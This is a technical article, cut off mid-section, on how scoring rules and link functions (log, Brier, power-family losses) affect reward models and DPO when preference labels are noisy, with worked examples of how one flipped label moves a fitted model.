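# Choosing a Scoring Rule for Reward Models Trained on Noisy or Adversarial Preference Labels

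## How preference labels become a reward, and how labels go wrong

A reward model assigns a number to each response from a language model, and is trained to give higher numbers to the responses people prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the group of techniques that turned raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, but most people can say which of two poems they prefer. So developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce responses with high reward.

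The fitting step needs a loss, a function that turns each comparison into a penalty. Nearly all developers use the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed label. The log loss is one of a large family of scoring rules, functions that penalise a stated probability once the outcome is known. Another is the Brier loss, the squared gap between 1 and the probability assigned to the observed label. Many of these rules would lead to the same reward model if correct labels were unlimited, but real preference labels are limited in number and some are wrong.

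### From one comparison to a loss

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison from HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. The user asks how to study for a test efficiently. One response is "That's a tough one." The other suggests breaking the material into parts, reviewing it every day and resting well. An annotator picks one, and the dataset stores the choice as a preference label, which records that one of two responses to the same prompt was judged better.

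The reward model then scores both responses. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response, a design Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This number is the reward, r(x, y), of response y to prompt x. The margin, m, is the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other.

To get from a margin to a probability, developers borrow a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that an item wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is exp(r), that share works out as

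P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)),

the logistic function of the margin. Only differences in reward matter here, so adding ten to every reward changes no probability. The log loss is −log P, which equals log(1 + exp(−m)).

Suppose the model gives the study plan a reward of 3 and the shrug a reward of 1. If the annotator had picked the plan, m would be 2, the probability of that label would be 0.88 and the loss would be 0.13. But HH-RLHF records the shrug as the better response, so m = −2, the probability of the label is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, nearly seventeen times as large. Training can reduce this loss only by narrowing the gap between the two rewards or reversing it.

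Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, still use this loss to train reward models of up to seven billion parameters. The loss uses one bit per comparison, though annotators often supply more. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the Llama 3 team at Meta asked annotators for four grades of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two grades and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose keeping the grades as fractions. Each comparison gets a label Z between 0 and 1, and its loss is Z times the log loss for one response winning plus (1 − Z) times the log loss for the other winning. A tie is labeled 0.5.

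### What developers do with the reward

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. Any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order leaves the selected response unchanged.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model, or policy, itself. The developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty, beta times the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. (The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives by rewriting the whole objective as a single KL divergence that reaches zero at one policy only:

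π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times exp(reward / beta), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Practical training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how strongly the policy depends on the size of the rewards. A reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7 when beta is 1, and by almost 500 million when beta is 0.1. If a reward model's gaps are all twice too large, the effect is the same as halving beta. Inflated rewards can cause overoptimization, where a policy pushed towards high predicted reward stops getting better or gets worse.

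Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = beta · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + beta · log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The resulting margin m is beta times the log-ratio of the preferred response minus beta times the log-ratio of the other. DPO uses this margin in the same loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), so results about how a loss penalises a given margin apply to both DPO and reward models. Those results don't cover how training then changes the policy. Lambert notes that DPO can lower the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and the lost probability has to go to responses that no annotator compared. Lowering both rewards equally in a reward model has no such effect.

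### Four things called noise

Researchers use the word "noise" for labels that go wrong in quite different ways, and for some labels that are not wrong.

Annotators may disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged every pair. Annotators took opposing sides, with preferences that were more than slight, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples of these pairs that the researchers read, over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. Errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

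A reward model can learn from this kind of disagreement. Liu and colleagues treat a binary label as one random draw from the population, so if 70% of people prefer response A, a random annotator picks A with probability 0.7. The log loss is strictly proper, which means its expected penalty is lowest only at the true probability. With enough labels, the fitted reward gap between A and B would therefore settle at log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85. A small gap is the right output for a matter of taste, but majority voting, a common way to merge annotations, loses this information by recording the 70–30 split as a plain win for A. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and on every individual label. On MultiPref, the majority-trained model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.66 even where most annotators had declared a tie, compared with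 0.79 where they agreed on a winner. Using every label lowered these figures to 0.58 and 0.67, but predictions on divisive pairs still looked much like those on pairs where people agreed. Learning the split therefore requires the individual labels, but in that experiment they were not enough.

Random slips, by contrast, happen when an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button, reversing the label they would otherwise have given. The share of labels reversed this way is the flip rate, e, which is hard to measure directly. Wang and colleagues tried to find the reversed labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaging their margins. The average was negative for about 25% of the training labels, and for the studying pair it was −5.86. To check the method, they sorted held-out pairs by margin and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed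 with the original label 16% of the time in the lowest-margin group and 96% in the highest. If one trusts GPT-4, a strongly negative margin is therefore decent evidence of a slip.

A mildly negative one is not. Near zero, GPT-4 agreed 54% of the time, and in the example from that region both responses ask the user what kind of running they have in mind, so neither label would be an error. People are also inconsistent in a way that fits neither description well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave on similar prompts in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot conversations. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs. Some of that is carelessness, and some of it may be that the person had no settled preference.

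Accidental mistakes cancel out over many labels, at least in the sense that they favour no particular kind of response, but systematic bias does not. Annotators may reward length or tidy formatting regardless of content, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a person's state during annotation also shift their labels. AI judges also favour length and tidy formatting, as well as their own output and that of similar models. They are still popular because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent, and offers the rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are the reverse.

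Adding more judges does little to correct a bias they share. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best single AI judge matched the majority of three human experts on 75.3% of samples, compared with 69.2% for a vote among three AI judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, a vote among eight untrained AI judges also did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

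Finally, someone may choose labels to mislead. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, has flagged some votes as coming from bots or adversaries, and Driss and colleagues obtained 10,000 of them. Mixing these into ordinary votes could harm the resulting reward model, especially when there were few genuine votes. An attacker who knows the training method can do more damage than a bot by picking the pairs on which a false label is most harmful.

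A reward model should reflect real disagreement between people and ignore other causes of conflicting labels, but a single label doesn't show which cause is behind it. A response wins 90% of its comparisons if nine people in ten prefer it and nobody makes a mistake, but also if everyone prefers it and one label in ten is a mistake.

### How often annotators agree

Annotator agreement figures give a rough idea of the scale of the problem. Some are percentages, and others are coefficients such as kappa and alpha, which are 0 when annotators agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

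According to Wang and colleagues, two crowdworkers agreed on about 60 to 70% of comparisons in the early RLHF work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Recent agreement figures for unfiltered labels are not obviously better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers, and even after the researchers excluded the outlier, the other five reached an alpha of only 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

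Much higher agreement figures usually come from heavily filtered data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890. They recruited specialists, but they also kept only the three annotations per pair that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. Such filtering removes both annotators' mistakes and their real disagreements. Zhang and colleagues kept all annotations and measured 0.389 on HelpSteer2 and 0.268 on MultiPref.

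If two annotators each independently choose the more common label with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 65% then corresponds to q = 0.77. If all disagreement came from labeling errors, the flip rate would be 23%. But annotators often have real differences of opinion, so 23% is better read as an upper bound than as an estimate.

AI judges are sometimes compared with a single human vote, but more often with the majority vote. The table also includes two studies not mentioned above: *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), on which of two arguments is more persuasive, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on conversations with people who have dementia.

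| Source | Human reference | Agreement of the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Driss and colleagues | one Arena vote per pair, 155,577 pairs without ties | 68.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | majority vote | 72.0% |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | majority of three experts, 100 samples | 75.3%, kappa 0.44 (GPT-5-Thinking) |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | majority of three raters, 400 pairs | 81.3%, kappa 0.64 |

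Most of the AI judge's apparent advantage over people on persuasiveness comes from comparing them against different targets. The judge agreed with the human majority vote 72% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other only 56% of the time. A majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion, so it is easier to match. By the formula above, 56% agreement between two people means that each sides with the common verdict about 67% of the time, which cuts the judge's lead from 16 points to about 5.

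*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges fairly with humans on three sets of software-engineering ratings by scoring each human against the pooled ratings of the others. Overall, the best judges from the original studies scored below the humans, and three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did not consistently do better than those judges. The ratings were of single items, so the result may not fully apply to preference pairs.

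Even high agreement between judges would not show that their labels are right, because two judges may agree only because both favour longer answers. A developer has to fit the reward model without knowing which labels to trust, and the loss determines how much each label influences the model. Which loss should the developer use, and what would make one loss better than another?

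## Proper scoring rules and the link from probability to reward

With enough labels, a loss for preference labels should at least recover the true split among annotators. The log loss does this, so if annotators split 70–30, the model learns to predict 70–30. The Brier loss and infinitely many others also recover the true split, but some popular losses that look similar do not.

### What makes a loss proper

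Let p be the probability that the model gives to "A is better", and t the true share of annotators who would say so. Let L1(p) be the penalty when the label favours A, and L0(p) the penalty when it favours B. The expected penalty is

R(p) = t · L1(p) + (1 − t) · L0(p).

The loss is proper if, for every t, R is lowest at p = t, and strictly proper if R is lowest only there. The term comes from research on forecasting, which looked for ways to reward forecasters that encouraged them to state their real beliefs.

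One derivative is enough to check the two main candidates. For the log loss,

R′(p) = −t/p + (1 − t)/(1 − p) = (p − t) / (p(1 − p)),

and for the Brier loss,

R′(p) = −2t(1 − p) + 2(1 − t)p = 2(p − t).

Both derivatives are negative when p is below t and positive when p is above t, so both losses are strictly proper. In the 70% example, a model that predicts 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a model that predicts 0.7. Their expected Brier losses are 0.25 and 0.21.

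This guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to produce the right probability for every pair. When the model can't, different proper losses trade off errors across pairs differently.

### The weight function

The two derivatives above differ only in what multiplies (p − t). The same is true of every smooth proper loss. If R is lowest at t for every t, its derivative there must be zero:

t · L1′(t) + (1 − t) · L0′(t) = 0, so −L1′(t) / (1 − t) = L0′(t) / t.

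Let w(t) stand for this common value. Then L1′(p) = −(1 − p)w(p), L0′(p) = p · w(p), and R′(p) = (p − t)w(p). Conversely, any positive function w gives a strictly proper loss. Integrating the first of these derivatives recovers the penalty itself:

L1(p) = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc.

The integral is −log p when w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) and (1 − p)² when w(c) = 2. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971), and its most general form to Schervish (1989).

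They also explain what the weight means. Suppose someone will act on "A is better" only if its probability exceeds some threshold c. The penalty is c for acting wrongly and 1 − c for wrongly holding back. A proper loss adds up these penalties over all thresholds, with weight w(c) on each. If w(0.99) is large, the loss depends heavily on getting near-certain predictions right. For small errors, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by about ½ · w(t) · (p − t)².

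The table compares five rules. Buja and colleagues derived the boosting loss from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The spherical rule divides the probability of the observed label by the length of the vector (p, 1 − p). Its weight is minus the second derivative of its minimum expected penalty. The last column shows how much more weight each rule puts on errors near 0.99 than on errors near 0.5.

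| Rule | Penalty if the observed label had probability p | w(c) | w(0.99) / w(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | √((1 − p)/p) | ½ (c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 127 |
| Log loss | −log p | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 25 |
| Power family, g = 0.5 | formula below | c^(−1/2) + (1 − c)^(−1/2) | 3.9 |
| Brier loss | (1 − p)² | 2 | 1 |
| Spherical | 1 − p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) | (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2) | 0.36 |

The log and Brier losses behave similarly when the predicted probability is in the middle of the range. Agreement of 65% between annotators implies a majority share of 0.77, and the log loss puts only 1.4 times as much weight on errors near that probability as on errors near 0.5. The two losses differ much more on pairs where the model is nearly certain.

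All five weights are symmetric about 0.5. Preference labels require this because it is arbitrary which response is called A, and swapping the names turns p into 1 − p. Buja and colleagues were mostly interested in asymmetric weights, for problems such as diagnosing diabetes, where one kind of error does more harm than the other. In one example, they simulated 4,000 points on a square, with a true probability that rose like a spiral ramp, and fitted a linear model that could not follow it. Under the log loss, the model's 30% boundary was wrongly placed, roughly parallel to the true 50% boundary. A proper loss with its weight concentrated near 0.3 put the boundary close to the right place. The example is relevant to reward models, which also can't fit every pattern of preferences because they give each response a single number.

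The power family gives a continuous path from the log loss to the Brier loss. Its weight is

w(c) = c^(g−1) + (1 − c)^(g−1),

which tends to 1/(c(1 − c)) as g approaches 0 and equals 2 when g is 1. The penalty is

L1(p) = 1/(g(g + 1)) + (p^(g+1) + (1 − p)^(g+1))/(g + 1) − p^g/g.

The largest possible penalty is 1/g, reached at p = 0. A developer can therefore cap the loss at 10 by choosing g = 0.1, or at 2 by choosing g = 0.5, and the score stays strictly proper in both cases. Buja and colleagues credit the family to Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones (1998), who recommended small g for efficiency when the model is right and g near 1 for robustness. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2018) call it the density power score in *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*. They also describe a second family, the pseudospherical scores, which runs from the log loss to the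 spherical rule instead of to the Brier loss.

### The dispute over the log score

Forecasters' main argument for the log score is that it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. The Brier score for several outcomes also adds the squares of the probabilities given to the outcomes that did not happen. If the first of three possible outcomes occurs, a forecast of (0.50, 0.50, 0) gets a Brier penalty of 0.50, while (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) gets only 0.41, even though the second forecast gave that outcome a lower probability.

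With three or more outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that is local. Bickel (2007) credits the proof to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. McCutcheon later removed their assumption that the score is differentiable in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*. Other local proper rules require a looser definition of locality, as in *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) and *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011).

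But a standard preference label has two possible outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, so every rule in the table above depends on p alone. Bickel points out that the log, quadratic (Brier) and spherical scores rank forecasts identically in this case. Locality is therefore no reason to choose the log loss for ordinary comparisons, though it could matter if annotators ranked four responses or could also declare a tie. Even then, the effect may be small. Bickel rescored five years of Stanford exams in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to four possible answers per question. The rank correlation between log and quadratic totals was 0.991, although it was as low as 0.906 on single questions.

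Whether locality is desirable is also debatable. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) favours local scores and finds it odd to count anything besides the probability of the actual outcome, but concedes that locality alone doesn't settle the matter. Bickel has a better argument, which concerns someone using Bayes' rule to decide how far to trust two forecasters. The ratio of the forecasters' weights is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The difference between their log scores is the logarithm of this factor, and no other score has this property in general.

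The best-known case against the log score comes from Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*. Only the quadratic score satisfies Selten's four axioms, which Greenberg (2018) summarises in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. The rule must be strictly proper, the order of the outcomes must not matter, and adding an impossible outcome must change nothing. The fourth axiom, neutrality, requires the expected loss from believing one theory when another is true to stay the same if the two theories are swapped.

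The log score violates neutrality. If the true probability is 0.5 and a forecaster says 0.01, the expected log loss is 1.61 above its minimum. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecaster says 0.5, the excess is 0.64. Under the Brier loss, the excess is 0.24 in both cases.

Selten also objected that the log score is hypersensitive. As *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) summarises the complaint, the score has no bound and small changes in a forecast can change it greatly. If an event occurs after one forecaster gave it a chance of one in a thousand and another gave it one in a million, their log penalties are 6.9 and 13.8, while their Brier penalties are 0.998 and 0.999998. A forecaster who said the event was impossible gets an infinite log penalty, which no later success can offset. Greenberg had this problem in practice when building an app for training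 people to forecast, and wanted a floor on scores so that one terrible prediction could not make all the others irrelevant.

The demand for symmetry can be disputed. Friedman made a related demand, that a score should improve as the stated probabilities get closer to the true ones under some measure of distance. According to Bickel, Nau (1985) answered that this only adds a transitivity condition that is hard to justify. The asymmetry of the log score may even be an advantage. Suppose the true probability is 0.9, a cautious forecaster says 0.82 and an overconfident one says 0.98. Their expected Brier losses are equal, but the overconfident forecaster's expected log loss is 0.084 above the minimum, 3.4 times the cautious forecaster's excess of 0.025. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves a more general result, giving conditions under which the less informative of two forecasts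 gets the better log score.

Of Selten's two complaints, the one about hypersensitivity seems to me more serious for preference labels. Weather records are reliable, so a forecaster who calls rain impossible deserves a bad score if it rains. But a preference label may be a mistake, and then the enormous penalty falls on a model that was right.

### From probability to reward

A scoring rule applies to probabilities, but a reward model produces margins, so a training loss combines a scoring rule with a link function that converts between the two. The usual loss, log(1 + exp(−m)) for a margin m, combines the log rule with the logistic link.

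With the logistic link, the Brier rule gives the loss 1/(1 + exp(m))², which never exceeds 1, however low a probability the model gives the observed label. At m = −10 it is 0.9999, compared with 10 for the log loss and 148 for the boosting loss. However, the Brier loss is not convex in m. Its second derivative is 2p(1 − p)²(3p − 1), which is negative whenever p, the probability the model gives the observed label, is below one third. Below that threshold, the loss curve flattens as p falls, so a pair whose observed label gets a very low probability has little effect on training.

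Non-convexity is less of a drawback for reward models built on neural networks, because no loss can guarantee that they have no false minima, whereas a convex loss does guarantee this for a linear model. Buja and colleagues also studied how non-convexity affects the variance of the fitted parameters in linear models. For rules such as the Brier loss with a logistic link, the term that causes the non-convexity reduces this variance if the predicted probabilities are too close to 0.5 and increases it if they are too extreme, so the danger is greatest for a model that overfits.

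The Brier rule behaves quite differently with a linear link, p = (1 + m)/2. The loss becomes (1 − m)²/4, which is convex and unbounded. It also penalises margins above 1, even though the model has ranked the pair correctly. A margin of 3 corresponds to an impossible probability of 2 and has the same loss as a margin of −1. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss of this kind. Describing a training method as using "Brier loss" is therefore incomplete without specifying the link.

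Buja and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule has a canonical link, whose slope with respect to p is w(p), and that combining the two always gives a convex loss. The canonical link is linear for the Brier rule and logistic for the log rule. Under any canonical link, the derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − p), so a label's pull grows as the model gives that label a lower probability. A developer who wants the pull to fade instead has to use a different link.

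Unlike the scoring rule, the link also contains an assumption about people. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. Under the logistic link, each reward gap is 1.39, the gaps add up to 2.77, and A should beat C 94% of the time. Under the linear link, each gap is 0.6, the total is 1.2, and the predicted probability is 110%. Annotators' choices between A and C can show that a link is wrong, but they can only show that a scoring rule led to a worse fit.

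### How much freedom the theory allows

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far one can depart from the log loss and the Bradley-Terry model without losing the theory behind DPO. It replaces Bradley-Terry with a much broader class of choice models, in which y beats y′ with probability F(u(y) − u(y′)), where u measures how good a response is and F is any increasing function produced by the paper's assumptions. The probabilities of the two choices may sum to less than 1, which allows for annotators who decline to choose. The central assumption is a form of consistency: if A beats B at least as strongly as D beats E, and B beats C at least as strongly as E beats G, then A must beat C at least as strongly as D beats G.

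Their main theorem is that for any strictly increasing loss function ψ and any strictly increasing F, there is a strictly proper loss for which L0(F(z)) = ψ(z). When the functions are smooth, this loss can be constructed directly. The equation determines L0, dividing the derivative of L0 by p gives the weight function w, and the integral of (1 − c)w(c) gives L1. The function ψ need not be convex, but it must be increasing, which rules out the squared loss on the margin.

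Ordinary preference training limits this freedom. The construction produces whatever L1 is needed to go with L0, but training uses a single penalty function and applies it to whichever response won. If ψ and F are both the logistic function, then L0(p) = p, and its proper partner is L1(p) = −log p − 1 + p. In training, though, the penalty when A wins would be 1 − p, the mirror image of L0. The expected penalty is then t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p, which is lowest at p = 1 whenever t is above one half, so the loss does not recover probabilities. This loss is symmetric, meaning that its values at m and −m add up to a constant. The theorem is correct, but a developer still has to check that the loss is proper when L1 and L0 mirror each other. The Brier rule with a logistic link passes that check, so it is a non-convex loss that recovers the right probabilities.

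Locality also matters for DPO's KL penalty, which compares probabilities over all possible responses, far more than two. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the underlying loss for each response depends only on that response's own probability, it can be proper only if it is logarithmic. One can therefore replace the log loss on comparisons without changing the KL penalty, but replacing the KL penalty takes more care. They warn that AlphaPO, a DPO variant that uses a modified logarithm in this role, can lose properness. A safe alternative is to add terms for the responses that were not chosen, as ORPO, another variant, does.

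In a small experiment, they trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with an exponential loss and with non-convex versions that levelled off at 10, 6 or 3, and had a Gemini model compare the answers. Against the exponential loss, the versions capped at 10, 6 and 3 won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons, averaged over two runs. These results show that training with a non-convex loss can work, but they are too close to 50% to show that it helps. The experiment also did not compare the capped versions with the log loss, which is what developers use.

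### Losses that look proper

For a loss that depends only on the probability of the observed label, the check takes one line. Let ℓ(p) be the penalty when that probability was p. Then L1(p) = ℓ(p) and L0(p) = ℓ(1 − p), and properness requires

p · ℓ′(p) = (1 − p) · ℓ′(1 − p) for every p.

For the log loss both sides are −1, and for the Brier loss both are −2p(1 − p). Several similar losses do not satisfy the equation. The table shows what a flexible model with unlimited labels would learn under each loss when 70% of annotators prefer A. All rows use the logistic link to turn margins into probabilities.

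| Loss | Fitted probability | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Log or Brier | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Tempered log, (1 − p^a)/a with a = 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| Cubic, (1 − p)³ | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Focal, −(1 − p)² log p | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 0.73 | 1 |
| Absolute error, 1 − p | 1 | unbounded |

The tempered log modifies the logarithm to keep the penalty finite. It resembles the power family but is one-sided, because it keeps the p^g/g term and omits the term containing both p and 1 − p. Without that term, the fitted log-odds are the true log-odds divided by 1 − a. When a = 0.5, every reward gap doubles, which affects the optimal policy in the same way as halving beta. The cubic loss halves every gap. Buja and colleagues show that among losses of the form (1 − p)^r, only r = 2 is proper.

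Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a power of (1 − p), so that examples the model already gets right count for less. With a power of 2 and p = 0.7, the two sides of the test are −0.24 and −1.00. The fitted probabilities are too close to 0.5, and multiplying every reward by the same number can't correct them, as it can for the tempered and cubic losses. But a larger true majority always leads to a larger fitted gap, so a developer who knows the formula can work backwards from the gap to the share of annotators in the majority.

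The preference probability t can't be recovered from a margin fitted with the hinge loss. Between m = −1 and m = 1, the expected loss is 1 + m(1 − 2t), which is linear in m, so the best margin is 1 for any majority short of unanimity. A response that 51% of annotators prefer gets the same margin as one that 99% prefer. The hinge loss's fitted probability of 0.73 in the table is close to the true value only because the example uses 70%.

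## How far one wrong label can move the model

Losses that have the same optimum given unlimited correct labels can respond very differently to a single wrong one. Suppose a reward model assigns a 99.3% probability that a worked solution is better than a blank reply, and the next label marks the blank reply as better. The gradient on the reward gap from this label is about 75 times as large under the log loss as under the Brier loss. How far the model then moves also depends on how strongly the other labels counteract the change.

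### The influence function

Statisticians measure the effect of one observation with the influence function. If copies of a single label z replace a small share ε of a large dataset, refitting the model changes its parameter θ. The influence of z is the rate at which θ changes as ε grows from zero.

For a model that minimises its average loss, this rate has a simple formula. Let G(θ) be the slope of the average loss on the original data, and g(θ) the slope of the loss on z. The new fit solves (1 − ε)G(θ) + εg(θ) = 0. Differentiating at ε = 0, where G is zero, gives

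influence of z = −g(θ) / G′(θ).

The numerator is the label's push on θ, and the denominator is the curvature of the average loss, which measures how strongly the other labels resist a change in θ.

A fitting method has bounded influence if no single label, however extreme, can push this ratio past some fixed limit. It is redescending if the ratio falls back to zero as the label becomes more extreme. Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022) argue in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* that bounded influence is not enough, because the most extreme outlier can still shift the result.

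A preference label can be extreme in two ways. The model may give it a very low probability, or the two responses may differ so much that a small change in θ changes their margin a lot. The first depends only on the loss and the link.

### How hard a label pushes on its margin

The gradient weight is the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the observed label. A proper loss has slope −(1 − p)w(p) in p, where w is its weight function, and under the logistic link p itself changes with m at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

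gradient weight = p(1 − p)² w(p).

For the log loss, w(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) and the gradient weight is 1 − p. For the Brier loss, w(p) = 2 and the gradient weight is 2p(1 − p)². The table compares them with three other losses. Every loss in the table uses the logistic link except the squared margin error, (1 − m)², which is four times the Brier loss with a linear link.

| Loss | Loss at m = −5 | Gradient weight at m = 0 | at m = −5 | at m = −10 | Limit |
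|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared margin error | 36 | 2 | 12 | 22 | infinite |
| Boosting loss | 12.2 | 0.50 | 6.1 | 74 | infinite |
| Log loss | 5.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Power family, g = 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.35 | 0.087 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Brier loss | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The log loss on a single label has no upper limit and is about 1,000 at m = −1,000. But training follows the slope of the loss, which is almost the same at m = −1,000 as at m = −5. If a model gives 88% to the common verdict on a pair, each label that agrees with the verdict has a gradient weight of 0.12, so a label that the model strongly contradicts has about as much weight as eight of these. The main weakness of the log loss is that this weight doesn't shrink as m becomes more negative. The unbounded value matters when a developer compares finished models by their average log loss on held-out labels,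 where one label at m = −1,000 can decide the ranking.

The objection applies more strongly to the boosting loss. In *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, Li and Bradic (2015) attribute the sensitivity of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, to the unbounded weights it places on misclassified examples. Outliers are likely to be misclassified, so they gain weight and the algorithm keeps trying to fit them. Li and Bradic recommend non-convex losses whose slope is small at very negative margins, so that such points have little influence on the fit. One of these is the Savage loss, which Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2008) proposed for boosting in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*. *SPLBoost* (2017) gives its formula as 1/(1 + exp(2v))². Replacing v with m/2 turns this into the Brier loss with a logistic link.

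The Brier loss discounts only labels to which the model assigns a quite low probability. Its gradient weight rises as p falls from 1, peaks at 0.30 when p is one third, and drops to half that peak at p = 0.09. If two annotators agree 65% of the time, a typical minority label has a probability of about 0.23, where the gradient weight is 0.27, so ordinary disagreement keeps nearly its full effect.

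### The log loss sits on the border

For any proper rule with a logistic link, the gradient weight tends to the limit of p · w(p) as p approaches zero, because (1 − p)² approaches 1. If that limit is infinite, the weight on a contradicted label grows without bound. If it is positive and finite, the weight levels off, and if it is zero, the weight vanishes. The limit is infinite for the boosting loss, 1 for the log loss and 0 for the Brier loss.

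The log loss is a borderline case, the member of the power family with g = 0. In this family, p · w(p) behaves like p^g near zero, so every g above 0 gives a redescending push. The push can fade slowly, though. With g = 0.1, the gradient weight is still 0.60 at m = −5 and 0.37 at m = −10.

The test depends on the link function. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) derives the general formula, in which the gradient weight is (1 − p)w(p) divided by the slope of the link. Under a rule's canonical link, the gradient weight is always 1 − p, so it is bounded even for the boosting rule, and for the Brier rule it no longer falls back toward zero as p approaches zero.

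Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply the influence function to DPO. They find that DPO's influence is bounded but not redescending, meaning that a wrong label's effect does not fall to zero as the label becomes more implausible under the model. IPO's influence is unbounded, and three DPO variants designed for noisy labels are not redescending either. Their own variant, Hölder-DPO, is redescending, but its guarantee assumes that a model close to the truth would give flipped labels a probability near zero. That assumption is more plausible for errors on obvious pairs than for errors on close calls.

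### From the margin to the model

A wrong label can have an unbounded effect on the model even when its push on the margin is bounded. Suppose the reward is θ times a single feature, such as the number of correct steps in a solution. If two solutions differ by x correct steps, their reward gap is θx.

Take 100 pairs with x = 1, and let 88 of the labels favour the solution with the extra step. Both the log and the Brier loss give θ = log(88/12) = 1.99. Now add one pair with x = 10 and flip its label, so that it favours the solution with ten fewer correct steps. The margin for this label is −10θ, and its push on θ is ten times its push on the margin. Writing s for the model's probability at x = 1, the fit under the log loss must satisfy

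88(1 − s) − 12s − 10 = 0,

because the gradient weight of the flipped label is almost exactly 1. The solution is s = 0.78, which corresponds to θ = 1.27. One label in 101 has cut the value of a correct step by more than a third. Under the Brier loss, the flipped label starts with a gradient weight of about 0.000000004, and θ stays at 1.99.

The next table repeats the calculation for flipped pairs at other distances.

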